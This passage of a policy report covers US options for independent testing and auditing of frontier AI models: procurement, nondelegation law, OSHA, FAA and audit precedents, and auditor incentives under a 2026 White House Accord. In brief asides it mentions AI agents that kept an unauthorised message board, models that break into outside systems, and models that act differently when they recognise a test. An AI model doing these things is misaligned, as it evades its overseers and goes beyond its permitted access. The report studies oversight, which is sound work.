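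With an ordinary contract, the agency chooses the tests, sets the deadline and pays for the report. Purchases under $350,000 can follow simplified procedures and may take only weeks. Larger ones usually require a full competition, which can last six months to a year. A losing bidder can then protest to the Government Accountability Office, which has up to 100 days to decide. The protest usually puts the contract on hold until the decision.

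An agency that expects to test several models can avoid most of this delay by signing umbrella contracts with several evaluators in advance. It can then order each test separately, often within weeks. The contract binds only the evaluator, though, so the agency still needs the developer's agreement to provide the model.

A cooperative research agreement suits developing new tests better than urgent work, partly because the agency can't pay its partner. CAISI and Scale AI took about 20 months, from February 2025 to October 2026, to produce the first set of test questions under their agreement. The government chose chemistry as the subject, according to FedScoop, and Scale kept the questions private so developers could not train models on them. The best models answered about 67% correctly.

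An "other transaction" agreement is exempt from most purchasing rules, but an agency can use one only if Congress has authorised it to. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, can use these agreements to develop prototypes. Its $200 million agreement with OpenAI in 2025 was one. The department's innovation unit aims to complete such deals in 60 to 90 days, and the rules favour companies that have done little defence work, including most AI evaluators. A new method for detecting when a model recognises that it is being tested could count as a prototype. Running an established test on every new model would be harder to justify under this power because it is an ordinary service.

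### Research centres and borrowed staff

NIST already sponsors a federally funded research centre for cybersecurity, which the non-profit MITRE has run since 2014. NIST can give the centre work within the centre's purpose without a new competition, so a cybersecurity test of a frontier model could begin fairly soon. Testing a model for biological weapons risks would probably fall outside that purpose, and creating a new centre could take years.

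The Federation of American Scientists argues that such centres would add little cost because they already have federal contracts and secure buildings. The added overheads would be small, but an agency must still pay for each new task. The centres also compete with AI developers for the same few experts.

Borrowing those experts may be easier. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, an agency can borrow staff from universities and eligible non-profits, but not from for-profit companies. A loan can last up to two years and may be extended to four, and the paperwork can take a few weeks or months. Borrowed staff can help design tests and explain results to officials, but they can't provide the independence of an outside report. Federal criminal law also generally bars them from working on matters that affect their home employer's finances, so a METR employee on loan to CAISI could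 not help decide whether to give METR a contract.

### Accepting results from approved testers

An agency can also publish criteria for testers, approve those that qualify, and accept their results. The developer would then choose and pay an approved tester. A voluntary scheme could start within months if a good standard existed, but a binding one would normally need a regulation and a statute to support it.

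NIST has used private laboratories to evaluate encryption products since 1995. The laboratories test the products against a published standard, and NIST and its Canadian partner review the results before issuing a certificate. As with FedRAMP, products have often waited more than a year for the government's review.

BIS has used a private checker in a single export project. The consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal is the Commerce Department's approved security consultant for part of a Saudi university's supercomputer. The firm's *Verifying the Stack* (2026) describes how the project turned BIS's licence conditions into built-in checks against misuse by foreign adversaries. The firm discloses that it would benefit from wider use of such consultants, and admits that the project had unusual advantages, including individually negotiated conditions and strong government support. The project is evidence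 that BIS can use a private checker for a licence, but it did not involve testing whether a model was dangerous.

Somebody would also have to decide which evaluators of AI models were competent. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators, so that developers would no longer pick their own.

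### Obstacles to outside help

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but an agency can't simply accept free work. The Antideficiency Act bars officials from accepting "voluntary services" except in emergencies involving human life or property. The ban is meant to stop agencies from incurring costs that Congress has not approved. An evaluator can usually avoid this problem by agreeing in writing, before starting work, never to ask for payment.

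The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 can apply when an agency asks a group of outsiders for collective advice. The group then needs a charter, balanced membership and public notice of its meetings, although it can close meetings to protect secrets. But in *Food Chemical News v. Young* (1990), the D.C. Circuit held that the Act did not cover an expert panel that a contractor had assembled to advise the Food and Drug Administration. An agency that wants to avoid the Act should commission separate reports rather than ask its evaluators for a joint recommendation.

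Classified work is slower to arrange. An evaluator needs an agency or a cleared contractor to sponsor it, and its staff need their own clearances. A Top Secret clearance often takes more than six months, and non-US citizens can't normally get one. An evaluator with many foreign researchers might therefore have to leave its best people out of a classified test. For most evaluations, the agency would do better to keep the testing unclassified and have its own cleared staff compare the results with classified intelligence.

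Developers will also worry about their trade secrets. A federal statute threatens employees who unlawfully disclose them with up to a year in prison, but it does not generally cover contractors. The contract should therefore make the evaluator liable for leaks and limit who can see the model. The developer needs the right to enforce those terms itself, because it would suffer most of the harm from a leak.

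Conflict-of-interest clauses usually deal with three dangers: a contractor that judges its own or a client's product, one that gains an unfair advantage from secret information, and one that writes requirements that favour itself. Scale is an example of the first, because Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025, four months after the agreement with CAISI. There is no public evidence that this affected the chemistry questions, but an agency should still not rely on Scale alone to compare Meta's models with its competitors' models.

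### How far a private body may decide

All these arrangements are legally safest when an official makes the decision with the evaluator's advice, because the private nondelegation doctrine bars the government from giving a private body unsupervised power to govern others. The Supreme Court set out the doctrine's limits in two cases about coal.

In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners agree on wages and hours that would bind the rest of the industry. It objected especially to giving companies power over their competitors. Congress then passed a new law under which boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld that system in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards worked under the commission's authority.

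The leading modern case is *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2025. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses a private non-profit to estimate the costs of a fund that subsidises phone and internet services. The commission reviews the estimates and sets the rate that telecoms companies must pay. Opponents complained that the commission rubber-stamped the non-profit's figures. The Court ruled that an agency may use a private body's recommendations as long as they cannot take effect "without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given".

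The law is less settled when a private body enforces rules. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) describes a split between federal appeals courts over a private authority that polices doping and safety in horse racing. The authority can investigate, impose fines and sue, and the FTC can review its penalties afterwards. The Fifth Circuit ruled that this review came too late, because a penalty takes effect at once unless an official pauses it. The Sixth Circuit upheld the system on its face, partly because the FTC could use its rulemaking power to supervise the authority more closely. Both sides' requests for Supreme Court review were pending in September 2026.

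In *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the D.C. Circuit held that a federal agency may not let an outside body, even a state government, make its decisions without evidence that Congress allowed it. An agency may still use outsiders to gather facts or give advice.

Suppose an independent evaluator finds that a new model can carry out dangerous cyberattacks, and the finding would delay the model's release. The legal risk depends on what happens next:

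| Effect of the finding | Legal position |
|---|---|
| BIS reads the report and decides for itself whether to require an export licence | Low risk of a delegation problem, because an official decides before anything binds the developer |
| The developer must wait as soon as the evaluator reports, and can appeal to the agency | High risk, because the private finding takes effect first, as in the Fifth Circuit's case |
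| The delay begins after five days unless the agency objects | Uncertain. The FCC's rules had a similar deadline, but the commission had already reviewed the figures |
| The developer has voluntarily promised the evaluator that it will wait | Little risk, because the duty comes from a private contract, unless officials forced the developer to sign it |

In the first three cases, the agency must also have its own power to cause a delay, which CAISI lacks.

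Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an evaluator's accreditation, with the government giving final approval to its standards. Government approval of the standards fits *Sunshine Anthracite* well. The power to revoke accreditation is riskier if evaluators need accreditation to work, and officials should approve each revocation before it takes effect. An agency would also need Congress's authorisation to create a corporation to act on its behalf. If Congress created one and the government kept permanent power to appoint most of its board, courts might treat it as part of the government, and other constitutional rules would then apply, including those on how officials are appointed.

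A weak official review may be constitutional and still miss a serious danger. Workplace safety and aviation give some idea of how much supervision private testers need in practice.

### Testing laboratories for electrical products

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires many kinds of workplace equipment, especially electrical products, to be approved by private laboratories. Its rules once named two organisations, Underwriters Laboratories and Factory Mutual. Since 1988 OSHA has recognised any laboratory that meets its criteria, and it now recognises about 20.

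A laboratory must be independent of the manufacturers whose products it tests and the employers who use them. OSHA recognises each laboratory for particular test standards, initially for five years, and audits its work. The manufacturer pays for the tests. A product that passes can carry the laboratory's mark. The laboratory then inspects the factory to check that later units match the one it tested.

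OSHA does not review each product, so a private laboratory's refusal to certify a machine can keep it out of American workplaces. This arrangement is one of the closest precedents for an evaluator whose finding delays a release. It is easier to defend than the horse-racing system because the laboratory can't fine or sue anyone, and a manufacturer can go to a competing laboratory. OSHA also has clear statutory power to set workplace safety standards, whereas no agency has comparable power over frontier models.

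The system is cheap for the government. In 2010 OSHA rejected a proposal to let manufacturers declare their own products safe, as they often can in Europe. OSHA estimated that it would spend about $360 million a year policing those declarations, compared with about $1 million supervising laboratories. It was defending its own programme, but the gap is so large that supervising laboratories would probably be cheaper even if the estimates were badly wrong. The system's weakness is that OSHA approves laboratories slowly. The Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that OSHA had too few staff to decide applications quickly.

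Two laboratories that measure whether an electrical cable overheats should get the same answer. No comparable standard exists for testing a frontier model, and the developer may change the model a week after the test. OSHA's practice of recognising laboratories for particular tests would still work well for AI. An agency could approve one evaluator for cyberattack tests and another for biology tests without deciding whether either was competent in everything.

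### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) goes further and lets some manufacturers' own employees do certification work on its behalf. Congress expressly authorised this. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told a Senate committee that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

At Boeing, about 1,500 employees did this work under the supervision of around 45 FAA staff. They helped certify the 737 MAX, which had new software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, but later extended it to low speeds and gave it much more control over the tail.

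The final version of MCAS could act on a reading from a single faulty sensor. It did so on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Investigators found several failures in the certification:

- The Transportation Department's inspector general reported that key FAA certification engineers had not known how much Boeing had changed MCAS.
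- An international panel of aviation regulators found that information about MCAS was scattered across documents, which made it hard for the FAA to judge the whole system.
- A House committee cited a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of responding Boeing employees who did certification work reported undue pressure.
- Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided what training airline pilots needed.

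In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the people who do this work and barred managers from interfering with them. It also prohibited the FAA from delegating certain work on critical systems until the agency had checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots would react.

The crashes are strong evidence against letting a company control what its supervisor learns about a late change. They are not good evidence against all delegation, because American airlines had an excellent safety record under the same general system. A developer can change a model's behaviour with a short round of extra training, and an agency that relied on earlier tests might never know. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold, and that they lapse when those conditions change.

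Independent evaluators don't work for the developer, so they should face less pressure than Boeing's employees did. But an evaluator that works for months in a developer's offices and depends on the developer's staff for data could still become reluctant to report problems. The agency should speak to the evaluator without the developer present and be able to repeat some of the tests itself.

### California and Illinois

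A federal agency could save time by using lists and reports that states already require. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), California's AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors, and from 1 January 2029 nobody in the state may sell or conduct an audit the law covers without registering. Registered auditors may not review their own work and must keep their reports for at least ten years. In September 2026 the governor ordered officials to meet some of the deadlines about a year early.

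California's SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, adds a voluntary tier of Independent Verification Organizations, which must meet stricter state requirements. Senator McNerney's office describes the law as a flexible framework for assessing AI systems. Neither California law requires a developer to have an audit, although an audit may reduce the developer's legal liability.

Once Illinois's audit requirement applies to a developer, a federal agency could ask for the resulting report instead of paying for its own.

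Federal officials could use a state registration as one sign that an evaluator is qualified, much as they accept a state engineering licence. They should not treat a state-approved audit as a complete federal safety test. California's audits cover the controls a company needs to comply with state law, and the NSA may learn little about cyberattacks from them. The Justice Department's task force may also challenge state AI laws in court, so an agency would be safer copying useful state criteria into its own contracts, which would remain in force if a court struck down the state law.

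### A 30-day test by two evaluators

Suppose a developer agrees to share a new model with CAISI 30 days before releasing it to selected partners. CAISI already has umbrella contracts with two evaluators, A and B, and the developer has agreed that both may see confidential information. The developer can object to an evaluator over a specific conflict of interest, but it can't choose a replacement. CAISI has checked that neither evaluator has worked for the developer or a rival in the past year.

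Evaluator A tests whether the model can carry out cyberattacks and whether its safeguards stop them. Evaluator B tests whether the model stays within an operator's limits during long tasks. Both also run the same simulated attack on a company network so CAISI can compare their results.

| Days | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Check the model version and confirm that the test computers cannot reach the internet |
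| 4–10 | Run the shared attack separately, without seeing the other evaluator's results |
| 11–20 | Carry out the separate tests of safeguards and long tasks |
| 21–23 | Let the developer check the drafts for factual errors and trade secrets |
| 24–28 | Repeat disputed tests |
| 29–30 | Deliver two separate reports |

The evaluators need the planned release version, a version without safeguards and the model's full reasoning records. They can work on secured computers without receiving a copy of the weights. This access roughly matches the lowest of the four AI Assurance Levels and is not enough to rule out deliberate concealment.

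The evaluators' staff don't need clearances, because the tests use invented networks and public information about software flaws. CAISI staff with clearances compare the results with classified intelligence and keep that analysis separate. If the evaluators had to see the intelligence, CAISI would need to arrange their clearances long before the test.

If each evaluator uses eight people for six weeks, including two weeks of preparation, the work takes 48 person-weeks. At $250,000 to $400,000 per person per year, including overheads, labour costs about $230,000 to $370,000. Computing and data analysis might add $50,000 to $200,000, based on a few weeks of heavy use. METR's longer Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 worth of model access. The total is $280,000 to $570,000 for each evaluator, or about $560,000 to $1.1 million for both. This is close to the estimate by Brundage and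 colleagues for an audit at the lowest level, and amounts to 6% to 11% of CAISI's yearly budget. CAISI could afford a few such tests a year, but not one for every major model.

Each evaluator reports to a named technical official at CAISI and sends the same final text to the Commerce Department's inspector general. The inspector general receives a copy because CAISI's reporting line is uncertain. In October 2026 the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to two of the President's advisers, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The contract should let officials add comments to a report but not alter its findings. It should also require a public summary within 60 days, unless CAISI gives a written reason for withholding it. Otherwise, the agency might control whether the public learns anything.

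Suppose the model succeeds at the shared attack in six of 20 attempts for A, but only one of 20 for B. If the true success rate were the same for both, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 11. The evaluators should run more attempts before they argue about the cause. They then exchange their set-ups, and B tries the attack using A's instructions and software.

If B now gets a similar result to A, the original gap probably came from B's weaker set-up. The higher figure is then the better guide to what a skilled attacker could do. If B still can't reproduce A's result, both evaluators check the records for cheating by the model or mistakes in scoring. Averaging the two original figures to get 17.5% could hide the reason for the difference.

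If they still disagree on day 30, CAISI receives both conclusions and explains in writing which one it finds more convincing. CAISI can then warn the developer and recommend a delay, but it can't order one. If the developer refuses to wait, CAISI can send both reports to BIS, which would have to decide for itself whether the danger justified an export restriction.

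## External auditors under the White House Accord and the evidence on independence

The government chooses and pays the evaluators in the 30-day test described above, but under the White House Accord each company picks its own auditor and will presumably pay it. Pollution inspectors, accountants and credit rating agencies have worked on similar terms. Their record shows how the arrangement can fail and what makes auditors more honest.

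### The text of the Accord

President Trump signed the Accord on 29 September 2026 with leaders of six companies: Elon Musk (xAI), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) and Sundar Pichai (Google). According to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026), Microsoft also had representatives at the White House meeting but did not sign.

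Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company commits to four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also keep models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
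3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and accepted that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law over time.

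The words "operating as intended" narrow the external audit, because the company decides what it intends. Suppose a developer's policy is to review its agents' logs once a month. An auditor could confirm that staff do this and give the company a clean report, even though an agent could spend four weeks inside a hospital's network before anyone noticed. A good auditor would also ask whether a monthly review is enough, but the Accord does not require that.

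National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord contains no penalties, no supervising agency and no certification process. Kumari's *US AI accord* adds that it sets no single testing method. The accord also gives the auditor no right to see particular models or records, and nobody has to publish the results or send them to the government. If an auditor found that a model had broken into outside systems and reported this only to the board committee, the company would still keep its promise by fixing the problem.

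Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the Accord's lack of rules on auditors' qualifications, independence and conflicts of interest. Without such rules, two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits, so she would benefit from stricter rules, but she is right that the Accord lacks them.

### The December milestones

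The signatories met leaders of the Super Intelligence Force on 3 December and agreed dates for parts of the Accord. The table combines the White House statement, as CNA quotes it, with details from Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*.

| Date | What the companies said they would do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", and announce a roadmap and timetable for internal controls |
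| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord |

The companies will therefore hire auditors up to a month before settling the minimum standards. This could work well if the auditors spend January learning each company's systems. Letting the auditors write the standards and then test the company against them would be a mistake, because they would be judging their own work.

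The companies also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. They acknowledged that they needed standards for auditing internal controls, but gave no date for writing them.

None of the accounts of the meeting names an auditor, though a company may have hired one without announcing it. The likely candidates are technical evaluators such as METR, which understand model behavior, and assurance firms such as Schellman, which test company procedures. Desai argues that neither background qualifies a firm to assess everything. She describes a new service, offered jointly by the American accountants' professional body and AIUC, that combines a common type of security audit with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Combining the two skills makes sense, but a frontier developer can change its models several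 times between tests.

Without a common standard, careful auditors may also lose business to careless ones, as an auditor argues in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026). If a thorough audit costs $1 million and a checklist costs $100,000, a company that only wants to meet the deadline has little reason to buy the thorough audit.

### Whether a broken promise could lead to a case

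When reporters asked Trump whether the Accord was binding, he answered, "I think it's morally binding." The most plausible basis for a legal case would be the ban on deceptive business practices, but some commitments would support a case better than others. Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but whether its controls are "robust" is largely a matter of opinion. A company also commits to very little when it says only that a board committee aims to meet.

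The FTC would also need a claim the company itself made to customers. The dates come from a White House statement, so a company could argue that it never advertised them. A missed deadline might also be an ordinary delay. The FTC would have a much better case if a company told customers that an independent firm had checked its safeguards, even though that firm had designed them.

Investors in listed signatories, such as Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia, could sue over false statements that affected the share price. Courts usually reject such suits when the statement is a general pledge. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit ruled against investors in Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had promoted the company's ethics code while violating it, because such a code is "inherently aspirational". Companies face more legal risk from specific claims. After an explosion killed 29 people at a Massey Energy coal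 mine in 2010, a federal court allowed investors to sue over the company's statements about its safety record.

A false account of an audit could therefore support a case, but failing to hire an auditor on time probably could not.

### The pledges to admit embedded evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI had already made a promise that could go further than the Accord. On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators from outside organisations in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

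An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for an extended period, with continuing access to its systems and staff. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood got most of the agents' records only on their third visit. An embedded evaluator could have noticed the missing records much sooner, and perhaps the agents' unauthorised message board as well.

There is little public evidence of what the companies have done since the pledge. METR's 11-week assessment of AI research at Anthropic, published in November, is the closest example, but METR may have begun that work before then. There seems to be no comparable public report from inside OpenAI.

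Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. The answer depends largely on what the evaluator can examine without asking, whom it can tell about a problem, and whether the company can end the arrangement after a bad report. Outsiders would need to see these terms.

Banking shows that working full-time inside a company can also make inspectors less willing to object. Federal examiners have long worked this way in the largest American banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision. His 2009 report found that staff were too deferential to the banks and reluctant to speak up. A developer may also be able to dismiss an embedded evaluator, which the banks could not do with their examiners.

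### The conflict of interest

An auditor that upsets a client can lose the next contract. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a developer, keeps 30% as profit and expects the work to last five years. An honest but damaging report that ended the relationship would cost it $1.5 million in profit. If the auditor also sold the developer $3 million of consulting a year at the same margin, it would lose $6 million in total.

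A purely self-interested auditor would compare that loss with the risk of getting caught. If a dishonest report had a 10% chance of being discovered, the penalty would have to exceed $15 million to deter an auditor without consulting work, and $60 million to deter one who also consults for the client. The figures are invented, but they show why rules for auditors often ban consulting for the same client.

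Most auditors probably don't make this calculation. They are more likely to accept a narrower scope, give the client the benefit of the doubt or soften a sentence. The pressure is greater in a market with six main customers, because a specialist firm that works for two of them could lose half its income if one left. Refusing payment reduces the conflict of interest but does not remove it, because an evaluator still needs the developer's permission to return. METR's reluctance to contest some redactions shows this.

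Credit ratings provide unusually clear evidence that who pays for an assessment can affect the assessor's judgement. Investors used to pay for bond ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings on average than Standard & Poor's. Once Standard & Poor's charged issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

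### The trial in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix the conflict of interest comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. A 1996 court order required plants there with a high potential to pollute to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The plants chose and paid the auditors, who sent their reports to the state's pollution regulator.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a new system over two years at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half the plants to the new system and left the others under the old one. They published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

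The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, which was high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
- Other technical staff repeated a random sample of the measurements, about one in five, to check them.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate air pollution. The researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors chose numbers that would satisfy the regulator and still look plausible.

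Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement came from the changed incentives and not simply from better auditors.

Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest fall compared with the normal variation between plants. Most of the fall came from the worst polluters. The trial tested the changes largely as a package, so it cannot show how much random assignment or the repeat measurements would achieve without the other. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment for its audits in 2015.

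### What carries over to AI

An AI auditor that depends on one developer for its next contract has much the same reason to be lenient as an auditor in Surat had.

Repeat checks should also transfer well to AI testing, if the developer saves the exact version of the model and the test software. Suppose an auditor falsifies ten of 200 reported test results. If someone else repeats a random 40, the chance of including at least one false result is about 90%. If only one result is false, the chance is 20%, so repeat checks are better at catching repeated falsification than a single false result. AI test results also vary by chance, so the checker may need to repeat each test several times before treating a difference as suspicious.

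Random assignment is harder to copy from Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and enough auditors to share among them. Only a few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and some of them have conflicts of interest or lack expertise in a particular danger. A lottery between two eligible evaluators would still stop the company from choosing the more lenient one, but it would do little else.

An auditor can also compare an air pollution reading with a legal limit. The Accord has no equivalent limit, so an AI auditor could mislead readers without inventing anything, by testing the safest product or choosing easy tasks. Unlike a chimney's emissions, a model's behaviour may also change when it recognises a test, so two honest evaluators could reach the same wrong answer.

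The most important difference between the Gujarat trial and the Accord is what happens after the auditor reports. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant that broke the pollution limits, so plants had a strong reason to clean up once their auditors reported honestly. Under the Accord, the auditor's findings go to the company's own board. Copying the trial's changes would probably produce more honest reports, but they would make models safer only if directors, customers or the government acted on them.

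### Financial audits before and after 2002

American accounting firms largely regulated themselves until 2002. The large firms reviewed one another's work, and a board that the profession funded oversaw the reviews. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron, an energy company, and $27 million for other services. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. A month later, Andersen announced that its latest review, by its competitor Deloitte, had found its audit practice sound.

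Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after another huge accounting fraud, at WorldCom. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to set standards for auditors of listed companies, inspect their work and punish violations. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the PCAOB, which gets most of its money from compulsory fees on listed companies. The Act also barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. The audited company still pays its auditor, but its independent directors must choose and supervise the auditor.

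Several studies suggest that inspections helped. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Phillip Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some of which the PCAOB could not inspect because their countries did not allow it. Auditors it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in the client's financial controls. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett, 2020) found that share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings news after the inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

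Financial auditing still has serious problems. The PCAOB found that auditors had gathered too little evidence in 46% of the audits it examined in 2023 and in 39% in 2024. It tends to choose risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. A poor audit also does not mean that the accounts were wrong. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million, partly because its staff had obtained secret lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. An AI auditor could cheat in the same way if it learned in advance which of its tests someone would repeat.

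The Accord's board committee resembles the committee of independent directors that hires a financial auditor. But the Accord has no equivalent of the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of public companies, and its text does not bar an auditor from also consulting for the company.

### Who chooses and who pays

Under the Accord, no agency can impose a different arrangement on the signatories. Officials could still ask for one at their meetings with the companies, recommend one in guidance, or require one in government contracts.

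Under a pooled-fee system, the six companies would pay into a fund run by a separate non-profit, which would pay the auditors a fixed amount. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit providing a moderate level of assurance costs roughly $1 million, so six audits a year would require about $6 million plus the fund's running costs. The companies could easily afford this, and no auditor's fee would depend on pleasing its client. But pooling would achieve little if each company could still replace its auditor. If the companies controlled the fund, auditors might also avoid findings that embarrassed the whole industry.

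The companies would also need to consider antitrust law, because competitors that agree on what to pay a supplier can be fixing prices. They could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. A federal agency should not hold the money, because officials must normally deposit money they receive in the Treasury and cannot spend it without approval from Congress.

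Having the government select auditors would deal more directly with a company's power to replace them. When the Justice Department requires an outside monitor in a criminal settlement, the company usually proposes three candidates and the department picks one. CAISI could choose auditors for the Accord the same way if the companies agreed. A company could still propose three lenient firms, so CAISI would need the power to reject the whole list.

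The drawback is that officials could choose auditors for political reasons. The Defense Department has spent most of 2026 in a dispute with Anthropic, which might reasonably fear that officials would choose a hostile auditor or one that would pass on its secrets. Officials could also give a favoured company a lenient auditor. A lottery among qualified firms would reduce both dangers. Congress considered a similar idea for credit ratings in 2010, when the Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to certain complex bonds. The final law replaced this with a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never set up the system.

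### Rotation and duplicate checks

Rotation limits how long an auditor can depend on one client. It also gives the auditor a reason not to leave problems that a successor could find. Sarbanes-Oxley requires the partner in charge of an audit to change every five years, though the firm can stay. The European Union generally requires large listed companies to change audit firms after ten years.

Frequently changing the firm that evaluates a frontier AI company would waste scarce expertise. METR needed 11 weeks to assess one part of Anthropic's work, and a new evaluator would have to learn the company's systems from the start. In 2003, large accounting firms told the Government Accountability Office that if companies had to rotate firms, the first year of an audit would cost over 20% more than later years. Because there are only a few qualified evaluators, they might also go easy on one another's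 former clients, expecting the same treatment in return. It would be more practical to change the lead evaluator every two years and the firm less often.

Companies could still choose their auditors while CAISI repeated a random fifth of each auditor's tests. If the repeat tests cost a fifth as much as a $1 million audit, checking all six companies would cost $1.2 million a year, or 12% of CAISI's budget. The case for these checks is strong because the Gujarat reforms included repeat measurements, and the threat of a check can improve even the tests that aren't repeated.

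But CAISI would need access to each company's models, and the agreements it announced in May did not include Meta or Nvidia. The checks would also miss anything outside the auditor's original scope, such as a dangerous internal model.

### A right to publish

A right to publish lets an auditor report a serious problem even if the company wants to keep it private. Customers could then compare companies, and other experts could challenge a weak audit. The right to publish costs almost nothing and gives the government no power over the choice of auditor.

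A report could help attackers or reveal trade secrets, and a nervous company might give the auditor less access. The contract can address most of these risks by letting the company redact specified kinds of information while the auditor states how much is missing and whether it affects the conclusions. The auditor could report an urgent weakness to CAISI first and to the public after the company has fixed it. The right to publish would be much less useful if the company could redact anything it considered confidential, as the heavy redactions in METR's November report show.

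A company could still prevent an unfavorable report by dismissing the auditor before it finished. Securities law addresses the same problem in financial audits. A listed company that changes its auditor must announce the change within four business days and disclose certain recent disagreements with the auditor. The former auditor then writes a public letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. The signatories could adopt that rule in their contracts without action by Congress.

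### An industry self-regulatory body

The Frontier Model Forum could develop into a body that writes audit standards, approves auditors and disciplines members that ignore the standards. It already has access to technical experts, and its members share an interest in preventing a disaster at any one company, because it could bring strict regulation for all of them.

American nuclear power companies formed a body of this kind, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. It inspects and rates plants, and the industry's insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums. The ratings are confidential, which encourages frankness but leaves the public with little information. The institute's influence also depends partly on a government regulator. The institute had repeatedly criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but major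 changes came only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant in 1987, when inspectors learned that operators had been sleeping on duty.

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which began in the United States in the late 1980s, is a closer match for the Accord because it originally had no outside audits or real penalties. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that Responsible Care members reduced their pollution no faster than comparable companies outside the programme, and possibly more slowly. Together with the accounting firms' reviews of one another, this is good reason to doubt that the Forum could police its members without outside pressure.

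The Forum is still the most likely place for the companies to write a first audit standard, because they have already agreed to coordinate there. CAISI could publish its own draft and ask the Forum to explain any terms in its standard that are weaker. A list of approved auditors would be riskier, because the companies could use it to exclude evaluators that had criticised them.

Officials would do best to start with duplicate checks and a right to publish. Neither requires the government to choose the auditor or the companies to set up a new fund, and both can go into the contracts the signatories plan to sign by 31 December. Officials could also ask for a ban on consulting, a fixed term that the company cannot shorten because of a bad finding, and publication of the audit's scope before work begins.
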